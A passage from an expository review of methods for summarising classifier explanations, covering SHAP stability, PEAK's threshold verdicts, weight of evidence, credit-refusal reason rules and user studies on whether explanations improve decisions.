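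Hwang and colleagues repeated explanations five times, each time with a different background sample of 100 cases. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, with a neural network as the classifier, the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. A sampling method designed to choose more representative cases reduced this to 32.0%. On two smaller datasets, the feature that was most important on average ranked first in about 96–97% of runs.

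The contributions themselves changed little. The distance between two runs' full lists of contributions almost never exceeded the researchers' reference level for disagreement. Small changes can reorder features whose contributions are nearly equal, and this happened even for some predictions the model made with high confidence. Two similar topics can swap places without changing the verdict under PEAK's rule. But a Collaborative explanation shows only three topics, so a swap between the third and fourth would change what the user reads.

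Exact contributions can still change with the training data. In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) calculate how low or high each contribution could go if a few cases of unknown class were added to a tree, without rebuilding the tree. Each leaf, the end point of a branch, outputs the fraction of its training cases that belong to the class. If that fraction is 20/60, one more case of unknown class would put it between 20/61 and 21/61.

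In one of their examples, a decision tree predicts that a patient is diabetic. The ranges below allow for two added cases, placed where they would have the most effect. The shares come from applying PEAK's formula to the six features listed.

| Feature | Contribution | Range of its size | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma glucose | +0.357 | 0.334–0.365 | +0.60 |
| Diabetes pedigree (family history) | +0.108 | 0.099–0.114 | +0.18 |
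| Body mass index | −0.093 | 0.084–0.095 | −0.16 |
| Age | +0.029 | 0.027–0.034 | +0.05 |
| Pregnancies | −0.003 | 0.002–0.003 | −0.01 |
| Blood pressure | +0.001 | 0.000–0.001 | 0.00 |

Zhu and colleagues describe the prediction as "dominated by glucose", because glucose is clearly ahead of every other feature. Under PEAK's rule the case is Collaborative rather than Dominant. Glucose contributes 0.60, which is below the 0.7 required for Dominant, while the features supporting the prediction total 0.84 and body mass index doesn't reach 0.2. The explanation would name glucose, pedigree and age. It would leave out body mass index because it opposes the prediction, even though it contributes three times as much as age.

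This verdict is fairly secure. Even with the least favourable combination of values from the ranges, glucose's share stays between 0.57 and 0.63, the supporting features total at least 0.82, and body mass index stays below 0.2. If the threshold for Dominant were 0.6, however, the verdict would depend on where the two added cases fell.

For another patient, whom the tree predicts not to be diabetic, the ranges for glucose and body mass index overlap, so either could be the most important feature. PEAK's rule would still make the case Collaborative and name both. A verdict can therefore be more stable than a ranking, but it can also be less stable, since the photos with shares of +0.70, −0.30 and +0.69, −0.31 have the same ranking but different verdicts. So we can't infer how stable PEAK's verdicts are from research on the stability of rankings.

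Retraining is a larger change than adding two cases. Hwang and colleagues found that on the smaller datasets, retraining the model with a different random seed generally changed explanations more than drawing a new background sample did. PEAK's topics and random forest both depend on random choices, but Ayci and colleagues don't report how many photos would change category if they trained the system again.

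The way a feature is recorded can also affect its share. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a 22-year-old whose age has a negligible contribution once the researchers replace exact ages with ranges. If a feature's contribution shrinks like this, the other features' shares rise, and one could become Dominant without its own contribution changing. However, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that grouping ages in a census dataset barely changed the rankings for a random forest that the researchers kept fixed.

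### The same cases under other thresholds

The next table shows the cases above under three settings. Each heading gives the thresholds for Dominant, Opposing and Collaborative, in that order. The first setting tends to produce short explanations, the second is PEAK's, and the third includes opposing evidence more readily.

| Case | 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.7 / 0.2 / 0.8 (PEAK) | 0.8 / 0.1 / 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
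| +0.70, −0.30 | Dominant | Dominant | Opposing |
| +0.69, −0.31 | Dominant | Opposing | Opposing |
| +0.67, −0.17, −0.17 | Dominant | Weak | Opposing |
| Thesis example: 0.64, 0.21, 0.14 | Dominant | Collaborative | Collaborative |
| Patient predicted diabetic | Dominant | Collaborative | Opposing |
| Tiny effects: +0.004, +0.001 | Dominant | Dominant | Dominant |
| Child alone, public photo | Dominant | Dominant | Dominant |
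| Five features, summed | Dominant | Dominant | Dominant |
| Five features, topics as players | Collaborative | Collaborative | Collaborative |

The diabetic patient and the photo with two small opposing topics get a different verdict under each setting. Rounding could also affect the verdict for the thesis example, because its contributions are given to only two decimal places. If the unrounded values were 0.094, 0.026 and 0.016, the largest share would be 0.69, but with 0.0949, 0.0251 and 0.0151 it would be 0.702 and PEAK would classify the photo as Dominant.

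The last four rows don't change, so changing the thresholds within this range can't correct the sentence that gives Child as a reason for public, or show that an effect was tiny. Both problems arise before the rule applies its thresholds, when PEAK drops the absent topics and divides by the total.

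## What other ways are there to sort the evidence for and against?

PEAK's shares are relative, so its sentence doesn't show how far the topics moved the prediction. Other methods use different tests to decide what to mention. Some report strength on an absolute scale, while others leave it out.

| Method | An influence appears if | The reader learns its strength from |
|---|---|---|
| PEAK | Its share is large enough for the verdict | The form of the sentence |
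| Weight of evidence | Its absolute size passes a cut-off | Words tied to absolute size |
| Top few contributions | It ranks high enough | A signed number |
| US credit refusal | It was a principal reason for the refusal | Its presence on the list |
| Model built in named parts | It ranks high among the model's parts | The part's weighted score |
| PrivLEX | The classifier detects it in the photo | Nothing (only its direction appears) |
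| Text by a language model | The language model includes it | The language model's choice of words |

### Weight of evidence

Suppose a fever is twice as likely in patients with flu as in patients without it. Learning that a patient has a fever then doubles the odds of flu, whatever they were before. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of this factor. For evidence $e$ and hypothesis $h$,

$$\text{woe}(h:e) = \log\frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

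With natural logarithms, the fever has a weight of log 2, or 0.69. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight opposes it, and zero means the evidence is equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true.

The statistician I. J. Good popularised the measure from 1950 onwards. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, turned it into a method for explaining classifiers. The predicted class is the hypothesis and the case's features are the evidence. One attraction is that the measure separates the evidence from the prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone looks at the case:

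$$\text{log posterior odds} = \text{log prior odds} + \text{weight of evidence}$$

People tend to neglect prior odds when they judge probabilities, and many explanation methods don't display them.

Shapley values of the log-odds have a different zero point from the weight of evidence. In a naive Bayes classifier, a feature's weight of evidence is its whole term in the log-odds, and its Shapley value is that term minus the population average. Suppose 10% of patients have flu, and 80% of them have a fever, compared with 10% of the other patients. For a patient without a fever, the weight of evidence is log(0.2/0.9), or −1.50. But most patients have no fever, so the average weight is −0.89 and the Shapley value is only −0.61. The weight of evidence measures how strongly a normal temperature counts against flu, while the Shapley value measures how much more strongly it does so than the average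 patient's temperature.

Weights also add up over groups of features. If $S_1, \dots, S_m$ are the groups, the total is

$$\text{woe}(h:x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\frac{P(x_{S_i} \mid x_{S_1}, \dots, x_{S_{i-1}}, h)}{P(x_{S_i} \mid x_{S_1}, \dots, x_{S_{i-1}}, \text{not } h)}$$

Each term measures what a group adds to the groups before it. The order makes no difference if the groups are independent within each class, but otherwise it can matter a lot. If fever and chills always occur together and are eight times as likely with flu, whichever comes first gets a weight of 2.08 and the other gets zero. Shapley's formula would average over the two orders. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest using a single order, chosen by known dependencies, by the size of the weights or at random.

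The tutorial they wrote for their user study translates weights into words. The same words apply to negative weights, as evidence against the hypothesis.

| Strength of evidence | Size of the weight | Factor by which the odds change |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | Above 4.61 | More than 100 |
| Strong | 2.3–4.61 | 10–100 |
| Substantial | 1.15–2.3 | 3–10 |
| Not worth mentioning | Below 1.15 | Less than 3 |

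When there are many groups, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest displaying only those whose weight exceeds a cut-off, and they cite Good's rule of thumb of 2. They don't state the base of the logarithm, which determines whether this cut-off is moderate or very strict. A weight of 2 multiplies the odds by 7.4 in natural logarithms but by 100 in base 10. The scale in the table uses natural logarithms, although the same tutorial gives log 2 as 0.30, its value in base 10.

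### A worked example with three groups

The tutorial sorts six flu symptoms into three groups: respiratory symptoms, general feelings such as aches, and temperature. The likelihoods below are invented, and we assume that the groups are independent within each class. The last column shows the shares calculated from the weights with PEAK's formula.

| Group | Likelihood with flu ÷ likelihood without | Weight | In words | Share |
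|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory | 30 | +3.40 | Strong, for flu | +0.52 |
| Aches and weakness | 4 | +1.39 | Substantial, for flu | +0.21 |
| Temperature | 1/6 | −1.79 | Substantial, against flu | −0.27 |
| All three | 20 | +3.00 | Strong, for flu | |

If 10% of patients have flu, this evidence raises the probability to 69%. If only 2% have it, the same evidence raises the probability to 29%, and a classifier with a cut-off of 50% would predict that the patient doesn't have flu. An explanation that included only the strong evidence for flu would seem to contradict that decision, so explanations also need to include the prior odds.

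Under PEAK's rule, this case is Opposing. If every weight were a tenth as large, the shares and the verdict would stay the same, but all three groups would fall into the band "not worth mentioning", and together they would raise the odds by only 35%. An absolute scale therefore shows when effects are tiny, which shares do not. Adding a fourth independent group would also leave the absolute scale's wording for the first three unchanged, while shrinking all their shares.

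The ratings on this scale still depend on how someone chooses the groups. If aches and weakness were separate groups with a weight of 0.69 each, neither would be worth mentioning, although together they are substantial evidence.

We can't apply the scale directly to PEAK's contributions, which are presumably changes in probability. A rise of ten percentage points multiplies the odds by 1.5 if it starts from 50%, but by about 12 if it starts from 89%.

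### Where the weights come from

Calculating the weights requires an estimate of how likely the features are within each class, which most classifiers don't produce. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues therefore fit a second model to the classifier's predictions. In their user study, the classifier was a random forest, and the second model treated the features as normally distributed and independent within each class. The published totals match the forest's probabilities, but how the tool divides them among the groups depends on the second model. If two features carry the same information, a model that treats them as independent counts that information twice.

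The researchers found that they could estimate the weights accurately from limited data. However, the classifier in that test was a naive Bayes model, so the independence assumption was correct by design. As they acknowledge, the test doesn't measure the error that arises when the assumption is wrong. They also think the method mostly can't be applied to images yet, because the likelihood of an image is hard to estimate. A photo classifier that uses topic scores would be easier, since it has only a few numbers per photo.

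### More than two classes

With two classes, evidence against one is evidence for the other, but with six, the same influence can support the prediction over one alternative and oppose it over another. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues handle this by ruling out classes in steps. For a diagnosis of flu, the tool might first explain why the classifier favoured viral over bacterial diseases, and then why it favoured flu over other viral diseases. If there is no natural order, the tool looks for a split that the evidence supports well and that removes about half of the remaining classes.

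One of their examples is a news article that the forest assigned to the category Business with a probability of 75%. The first step compares Business, Social Media and World with the other three categories, and the evidence has a weight of 1.96. The second step rules out World with a weight of 3.74. The last step compares Business with Social Media, and the evidence has a weight of 0.92, which is classed as not worth mentioning on the scale. The prior log-odds are slightly larger, at 1.00, because the dataset has many more business articles. The final choice therefore depended as much on the frequency of the categories as on the article's content, which PEAK's sentences cannot express.

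### What practitioners did with it

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested the tool with ten machine-learning practitioners, picked at random from 41 survey respondents. The participants rated their familiarity with weight of evidence at an average of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 7. They worked through a tutorial of about 40 minutes, then used the tool to explain why the forest had put news articles in particular categories. They could view the 53 features singly or in groups such as length, and see the explanation all at once or in steps.

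All ten participants switched between single features and groups, and neither was a clear favourite. Participants with more machine-learning experience tended to rely on single features, while those who dealt with customers answered more often in terms of groups. Seven used the stepwise explanations to answer accurately why the model had rejected certain categories.

Seven also struggled with prior probabilities in the tutorial, and most ended up ignoring or misusing them. Some confused a negative weight with a negative feature value, which led two of them to give wrong answers. Any display that marks opposition with a minus sign could cause the same confusion. The study had no comparison group given another kind of explanation and no participants from outside the field, so it can't show whether weights of evidence work better than shares, or whether PEAK's intended users would understand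 them.

### The top few contributions

A simpler approach ranks the contributions by size and reports a fixed number of them. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (Văduva, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) does this in a system that helps journal editors detect peer reviews written by AI. A language model scores each review from 0 to 1 on eight markers, such as repetition and a lack of personal remarks, and a classifier uses the scores to estimate the probability that AI wrote the review. The editor's report lists the five markers with the largest SHAP values, each with its signed value and the note "toward AI" or "toward Human".

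This rule includes opposing evidence whenever it is large enough to make the list. In the earlier example of a patient whom a decision tree predicts to be diabetic, PEAK's rule would leave out body mass index because it opposes the prediction. A list of the top three would include it and leave out age instead. But a fixed number can be too high or too low. A list of five for the same patient would include the number of pregnancies, which contributes only −0.003. If there were 20 equally important topics, a list of five would cover only a quarter of the total importance.

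The report also gives an overall verdict in words, which doesn't use the SHAP values. The indicators that AI wrote the review are "STRONG" if the probability is above 0.8 and at least three markers score above 0.7. They are "MODERATE" if the probability is above 0.6 and at least two markers score above 0.7, and "WEAK" for any other review with a probability above 0.4. A review with a probability of 0.99 and only one marker above 0.7 therefore gets the verdict "WEAK".

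This is likely to happen with disguised reviews. Văduva and colleagues had two language models write 1,000 reviews that deliberately avoided the markers. These averaged below 0.34 on every marker, so few can have had three scores above 0.7. Yet the best classifiers correctly labelled 99.6% of a test set that included disguised reviews. They may have learned to treat unusually low scores as signs of AI too. On the marker for a lack of personal remarks, the disguised reviews averaged less than 0.05, while reviews by people averaged 0.41. For a review that the classifier rates as almost certainly written by AI, an editor could then see a verdict of weak evidence above a marker that has low severity but contributes towards AI.

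### Reasons for refusing credit

US law governs which influences a lender has to mention. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives refused applicants a right to the specific, principal reasons for the decision. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that citing internal policies or a failing score isn't enough.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the regulation, sets no fixed number of reasons in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. It advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant, but it forbids lenders to leave out any factor that was a principal reason. A lender with five principal reasons therefore could not drop the fifth to shorten the list. The CFPB doesn't define "principal" there by a share or a size.

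The reasons must be factors that the scoring system used, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness. The commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example. Lenders don't have to explain how a factor counted against someone, so they can write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. The applicant isn't told how much each factor mattered or which ones counted in their favour, so there is no equivalent of PEAK's "even though".

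The commentary accepts two ways of selecting the reasons, and any other method that gives substantially similar results. Both select the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average, taken either over all applicants or over only those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. For a score that adds up points, using the average over all applicants is the same calculation as the Shapley contributions of a linear model with all applicants as the baseline.

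The order of the reasons can change depending on which average the applicant is compared with. The earlier lender's score starts at 10, adds 2 points per thousand of income and subtracts 5 per missed payment. If the pass mark is 80, an applicant who earns 36 thousand and has missed three payments fails with 67. The average applicant earns 40 thousand and has missed one payment, while those who barely pass also earn 40 thousand on average but have missed two. Missed payments are therefore the larger reason in a comparison with the average applicant (10 points against 8 for income), but income is the larger reason in a comparison with those who barely pass (8 points against 5).

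| Compared with | Income | Missed payments | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −8 | −10 | Missed payments |
| Applicants who barely passed | −8 | −5 | Income |

The second comparison seems more useful to an applicant who wants to know what kept them from being approved. If a score has only two factors, the lender could list both, but if it has 20, the choice of comparison could determine which four the applicant reads.

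Some systems automatically refuse an application because of a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, and the lender must then disclose that fact. This is stricter than PEAK's dominance, because the other factors could not have changed the outcome, however favourable they were. When a points system gives a borderline result and an employee then refuses the application, the lender's reasons have to come from both stages.

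A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose up to four key factors that lowered a credit score they used, or five if one of them is the number of inquiries. Listing these doesn't satisfy Regulation B, because they explain the score and the applicant is entitled to the reasons for the lender's decision. Similarly, when a classifier takes another model's score as an input, the factors behind that score don't by themselves explain the classifier's decision.

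The CFPB also publishes a sample notice with a checklist of reasons, such as "Insufficient number of credit references provided". These reasons come from an outside vocabulary, but they are much narrower than most topics. Personal Information, one of the groups that Jullum and colleagues used for car insurance, would probably be too vague for a refusal notice.

### Recent changes to the credit rules

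The duty to state reasons has survived several changes since 2025. On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars about refusal notices, according to the list in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. One covered decisions based on complex algorithms, and the other covered the use of the sample forms. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the agency withdrew them along with 65 other documents and didn't dispute the content of any of them in the withdrawal notice. The circulars were guidance, so the regulation stayed in force.

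In April 2026 the agency amended Regulation B. According to the overview in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the changes removed liability for practices that have a discriminatory effect without discriminatory intent, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special credit programmes. They took effect on July 21, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). In May, a second rule removed "denial-reason data" from the regulation, meaning statistics that lenders report about small-business loans. The overview mentions no change to the notices of reasons that applicants receive.

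Colorado is taking a different approach. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from January 1, 2027, banks must show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or a new account, and let them correct errors. Full disclosure avoids disputes about which reasons were principal and lets applicants spot errors in data that a summary would have left out. But it doesn't tell them which data mattered, so it complements a duty to state the principal reasons.

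### Models built in named parts

A designer can also build the topics into the classifier. Chen, Lin, Rudin and colleagues (2018) did so in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, their entry to a competition held by the credit-scoring company FICO. Their model has two layers. The first sorts 23 features of a borrower's credit history into ten named subscales, such as delinquency, and turns each subscale into a risk score between 0 and 1. The second combines the ten scores into an overall risk. In simplified form,

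$$r_k = \sigma\Big(b_k + \sum_{i \in k} f_i(x_i)\Big), \qquad p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k r_k\Big)$$

Here $f_i(x_i)$ is the number of points for feature $i$, $r_k$ is the score of subscale $k$, $w_k$ is its weight, and $p$ is the predicted risk. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Each subscale adds $w_k r_k$ to the log-odds of the overall risk, so nobody has to estimate a topic's contribution or choose between summed and group Shapley values. A subscale also can't become dominant just because it has many features, since its score never exceeds 1. If the delinquency points total 4, the subscale's score is 0.98, and two more points raise it only to 0.998. In a plain sum, those two points would count as much as the first two.

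The structure doesn't determine which subscales oppose the decision. A subscale with a positive weight always adds to the risk, even for a borrower with an excellent record. We can say it counts in the borrower's favour only if we compare its score with a baseline such as the average, as with a linear model. Features within a subscale can also cancel each other out.

The researchers offer a second kind of explanation, which gives a short list of conditions that the borrower meets instead of ranking contributions. The conditions are chosen so that the model makes the same prediction for everyone in the dataset who meets them all. Readers can check this by counting cases. A share of 0.7 doesn't guarantee the same prediction in this way. However, several different lists may fit the same borrower, and none of them shows the evidence against the prediction.

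### Presence and direction without size

PrivLEX, the photo classifier that scores 131 legal concepts, selects concepts by how clearly they appear in the photo. If $c_j$ is the similarity score between the photo and concept $j$, the number of concepts it displays is

$$k = \max\big(\text{number of concepts with } c_j > 0.245,\; 3\big)$$

It shows the $k$ highest-scoring concepts and colours each one by whether its weight in the classifier is positive (private), negative (public) or zero. Baranouskaya and Cavallaro chose 0.245 after comparing the scores of relevant and irrelevant concepts on a random set of training photos.

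Baranouskaya and Cavallaro leave out the size of the weights because it partly reflects the training data. The classifier tends to give larger weights to concepts that it detects more consistently, so one that is rare in the training photos can get a small weight even if most people would consider it very private. They do use the sizes when they compare whole datasets, where such imbalances are part of what they want to find.

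This is a good reason not to present a weight as a measure of how private something is, but a weaker reason to leave the weight's size out of an explanation of the classifier's decision. A concept that has a large weight only because the training data were unbalanced still had a large influence on the decision.

The rule can also omit the concept that decided the case. Suppose three concepts score 0.27, 0.26 and 0.25 and have weights close to zero, while a fourth scores 0.24 and has a weight many times larger. The user sees only the first three. Concepts with a weight of exactly zero can be shown too, and there may be many such concepts because the training method is designed to push weights to zero. A concept can be relevant to privacy and still have a weight of zero if it overlaps so much with another concept that the classifier needs only one of the two.

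Even the direction can mislead when no concept is clearly present, because the rule still shows three concepts. If one of them has a positive weight but scores below its average, it moves this photo's prediction towards public relative to the baseline, even though its colour indicates private.

These faults matter less if we read the display as a list of personal information the photo may reveal, which is close to the purpose Baranouskaya and Cavallaro describe. Someone deciding whether to post a photo may want to know that it shows a passport, even if the passport didn't decide the label. But PEAK's sentence is presented as the reason for the label, so it has to get the influences right.

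### Prose written by a language model

Each of these methods fixes in advance what the reader will see. Alternatively, a language model can write the explanation from the contributions. In *Tell Me a Story!* (2023), Martens, Hinns and colleagues introduced XAIstories, which turns SHAP values into a short narrative about the prediction. *Explingo* (2024), by Zytek, Pidò and colleagues, adds a second component that grades each narrative for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. The researchers found that a few good examples in the prompt improved the narratives, but grading was still difficult in complex domains.

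A language model can confuse a supporting topic with an opposing one in any sentence, and the text may read just as well, whereas a template makes this mistake only if its code is wrong. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) proposed a way to measure such errors. A second language model extracts the rank, sign and value that the narrative gives for each feature, and a program compares these with the original table. Accuracy is the share of correct entries, calculated separately for ranks, signs and values.

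Small error rates per feature add up over a whole narrative. If a language model gets 98% of signs right and its errors are independent, about 8% of narratives that mention four features will have at least one wrong sign. Per-feature accuracy can therefore make the narratives seem more reliable than they are.

Invented reasons are harder to count. A SHAP table may show that a borrower's age raised the predicted risk, but it doesn't show why. A narrative might add that younger people have less stable incomes. That may be true, but nothing in the table indicates that the classifier learned it. The narrative would still have the sign and rank of age correct. Such additions are partly why people write narratives, since they connect features that would otherwise be a bare list. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues extract these assumptions too and try to measure how plausible they are. But plausibility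 is the wrong test for an explanation of the classifier, because the classifier may have relied on something implausible.

Checks of rank and sign also don't test whether the wording matches the size of an influence. For the patient predicted to be diabetic, glucose ranks first and supports the prediction, with a share of 0.60. A narrative would pass these checks whether it described the prediction as "almost entirely" or "mainly" due to glucose. A designer could prevent this by giving the language model a fixed word for each range of sizes, as the scale for weights of evidence does, and rejecting any narrative that uses a different word.

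## Do these summaries help people or other software?

A summary can get every sign and rank right and still not help its reader. Ayci and colleagues tested PEAK's explanations by asking people to rate them and by passing PEAK's verdicts to PURE, the privacy assistant that asks its user about photos whose classification is uncertain. The ratings were fairly good, and PURE could ask about fewer photos. But in larger experiments with other systems, which measured people's decisions, explanations mostly raised confidence or reliance on the AI without making decisions more accurate.

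### How people rated PEAK

After a pilot with five people, Ayci and colleagues ran an online survey with 57 respondents. Each saw 16 photos with explanations, in random order. Two explanations were deliberately irrelevant as a check, and the researchers excluded 12 people who didn't respond to them properly. The other 45 rated three statements about each explanation from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

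| Statement | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation has sufficient detail | 3.88 | 1.12 |
| The explanation is satisfying | 3.62 | 1.28 |
| I understand the reason for the label | 3.80 | 1.33 |

In more than 70% of answers, respondents agreed that the detail was sufficient, and in more than 60%, that the explanation was satisfying. They were most divided on understanding, where "strongly agree" was the most common answer but "strongly disagree" was also more common than for the other two statements.

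The scores varied with the verdict. Understanding fell to 3.47 for Opposing photos, and satisfaction fell to 3.27 for Weak ones. Someone who sees substantial evidence for and against a decision has good reason to be less sure why the classifier made it, so the lower understanding score isn't necessarily a fault in the explanations. The particular photos may also have affected the scores, because only 14 of the explanations were genuine, an average of 3.5 per verdict. The paper doesn't report how many photos had each verdict.

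Participants rated explanations for private photos lower than those for public ones, especially on understanding. More than half of the answers for public photos were "strongly agree", compared with around 30% for private photos. Ayci and colleagues suggest that privacy is subjective and so harder to explain. The labels may also have lowered the ratings, because a photo counted as private if a single annotator marked it private. A participant who thought such a photo was obviously public might well say they didn't understand the label, however clear the explanation was.

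The survey's main weakness is that it had no comparison. Participants didn't rate a plain list of tags, a bar chart or a label without an explanation, so we can't tell whether the topics or the four verdicts contributed anything to the scores. The irrelevant explanations used as attention checks could have served as a rough comparison, but the paper doesn't report their ratings. About a fifth of the respondents failed these checks and were excluded. They may have been inattentive, or they may have found an irrelevant explanation good enough, in which case excluding them removed the people most likely to accept a bad explanation.

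Participants also never had to predict how PEAK would label a new photo or find a photo it had labelled wrongly. The survey therefore shows that a fairly young and well-educated group liked the explanations, but not that the explanations taught them how PEAK works.

### Are topics easier to read than single features?

The most direct comparison of grouped and ungrouped contributions comes from psychiatry. In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on interview transcripts to identify people at high risk of psychosis. The interview questions follow a fixed order and cover 15 symptom areas, such as ideas of guilt, so the topics and their names already existed. Twenty-eight clinical experts, including psychiatrists, psychologists and research assistants, rated how interpretable they found seven ways of presenting the SHAP values.

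| Presentation | Mean rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of words | 2.18 |
| Transcript coloured by contribution | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptom areas | 3.71 |
| One narrative | 4.08 |
| Several narratives | 4.21 |
| One key sentence | 4.25 |
| Symptom chart with a narrative | 4.32 |

The two bar charts differ mainly in whether they group the words, and grouping raised the rating by about 1.5 points. Single words taken from a long interview are a weak baseline, though. A photo tag such as "baby" makes more sense by itself, so grouping may help less with photos.

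The written formats scored higher than the symptom chart alone. They include details of what the patient reported, such as dwelling on past problems, while the chart only names the symptoms. PEAK's circles similarly combine a topic's name with tags from the photo, although a few tags give much less detail than a sentence. Fong and colleagues had developed the new formats with clinicians. The questionnaire collected only opinions, and none of the experts had to use the explanations to make a diagnosis.

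### Does text work better than a chart?

People may prefer summaries partly because they prefer text. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tested explanations of QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. Members of the public and medical students saw SHAP values as a chart, or the results of a simpler method, Occlusion-1, as either a chart or text. Occlusion-1 sets one feature at a time to its baseline value and records how much the prediction changes.

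Participants thought they understood Occlusion-1 better and trusted it more. But when the researchers took the format into account, only the text version did better than the SHAP chart. They concluded that format often matters more than content.

The text that participants preferred gives the effect of changing each feature alone, rather than dividing the prediction among the features. One example patient has a 31.9% risk of cancer. According to the text, difficulty swallowing increased the risk by 30.8 percentage points, age by 28.7, indigestion by 22.1, heavy smoking by 17.7 and loss of appetite by 11.3, while body mass index lowered it by 2.2. These figures total about 108 points, more than three times the entire risk. Each figure is correct on its own, but adding them counts the same risk several times. A reader could find every line clear and still misunderstand how the factors combine.

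The benefit of text also depends on the reader. In a preliminary comparison in *ContextualSHAP* (2025), lay readers' clarity ratings averaged 1.55 for SHAP charts alone, 2.64 with a generic written explanation and 3.28 with text adapted to the context. Doctors gave high ratings throughout and preferred concise output. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals strongly supported SHAP charts, though several first needed the axis explained. One clinician liked a chart because its top factor was the one they would have guessed. Such agreement is reassuring but could also make a wrong prediction seem right.

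Experts consulted in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what European data-protection law requires of explanations, were more doubtful about SHAP charts. Some found them confusing or potentially misleading, and one suggested plain text for the average consumer. However, customers could use the charts to see where to inquire further, and so contest a decision without fully understanding the explanation.

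People don't always prefer the explanations that best help them avoid mistakes. In an experiment with 30 participants, *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) found that explanations in words were the most popular and led to better performance than maps of important features. Decision trees were the least popular, but participants made fewer mistakes in a row with them than with either alternative.

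### Do people make better decisions?

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) measured decisions directly. They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who decided whether each case was a risk. Participants saw no explanation for some cases and a bar chart of Shapley values with short reasons in words for the others. The researchers used the same display to test eight versions of the Shapley calculation, which differ in how they treat unknown features.

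None of the eight versions of the explanation reliably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds without an explanation, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. For the version with the best result, the published standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7 for this odds ratio.

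Confidence was easier to change. Conditional averaging raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%, and two other versions raised the odds by about half. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily. Participants were also less confident when the contributions were concentrated in a few features. This doesn't support the common assumption that fewer reasons are easier to accept, though participants could still see the smaller contributions, which PEAK often hides.

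Explanations in prose gave a similar result. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people each made 20 decisions about whether a student passed a course or whether an adult's income was above a threshold. All of them saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

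The explanations had no significant effect on participants' accuracy. People given neutral explanations followed the AI more often than those who saw only its predictions. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of this increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, which would explain why accuracy didn't improve. About 30% of participants beat the AI's accuracy with predictions alone, and 31% did so with neutral explanations. The figure was 23–24% with the two persuasive styles, but this drop could be due to chance.

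GPT-4o wrote these explanations itself to support its predictions, rather than summarizing measured contributions. The experiment therefore tests the effect of adding prose, but it doesn't show what would happen if the prose described the model accurately. Some evidence suggests that accurate prose can improve understanding. Marusich and colleagues cite tests in which people who read XAIstories, narratives written from SHAP values, understood the model's reasoning much better than people who read the raw values. However, the narratives didn't change how often readers' decisions agreed with the AI's.

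Other forms of explanation can also lead people to follow wrong predictions. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reviews earlier experiments. In one, feature-based explanations tended to increase over-reliance when the AI was wrong. In another, on stock trading, people over-relied on a confident but mistaken AI more often when it gave similar examples than when it explained the features. Replacing topic summaries with examples may therefore not solve the problem.

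### What does the explanation add?

An explanation is more likely to improve a decision if it contains something the reader didn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments. In one, people had to detect deceptive texts, and all three types of explanation reliably improved their accuracy. In the other, people judged whether texts were positive or negative, and explanations helped little. The reanalysis found that the explanations in the second experiment contained almost no useful information that people couldn't work out for themselves.

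This could limit how much PEAK helps its users. Someone deciding whether to post a photo of a child can already see the child, so they learn little about the photo from the topic Child. They do learn something about the classifier, which may help if they want to know when to distrust it. Pointing out a document in the background that they had missed would probably be more useful for deciding whether to post.

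*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) describes a test of a similar idea with SHAP itself, in which people estimated sale prices with the help of an AI. Ordinary SHAP explanations tended to pull their estimates closer to the AI's. ILIV-SHAP, a version designed to highlight information that people lacked, did not.

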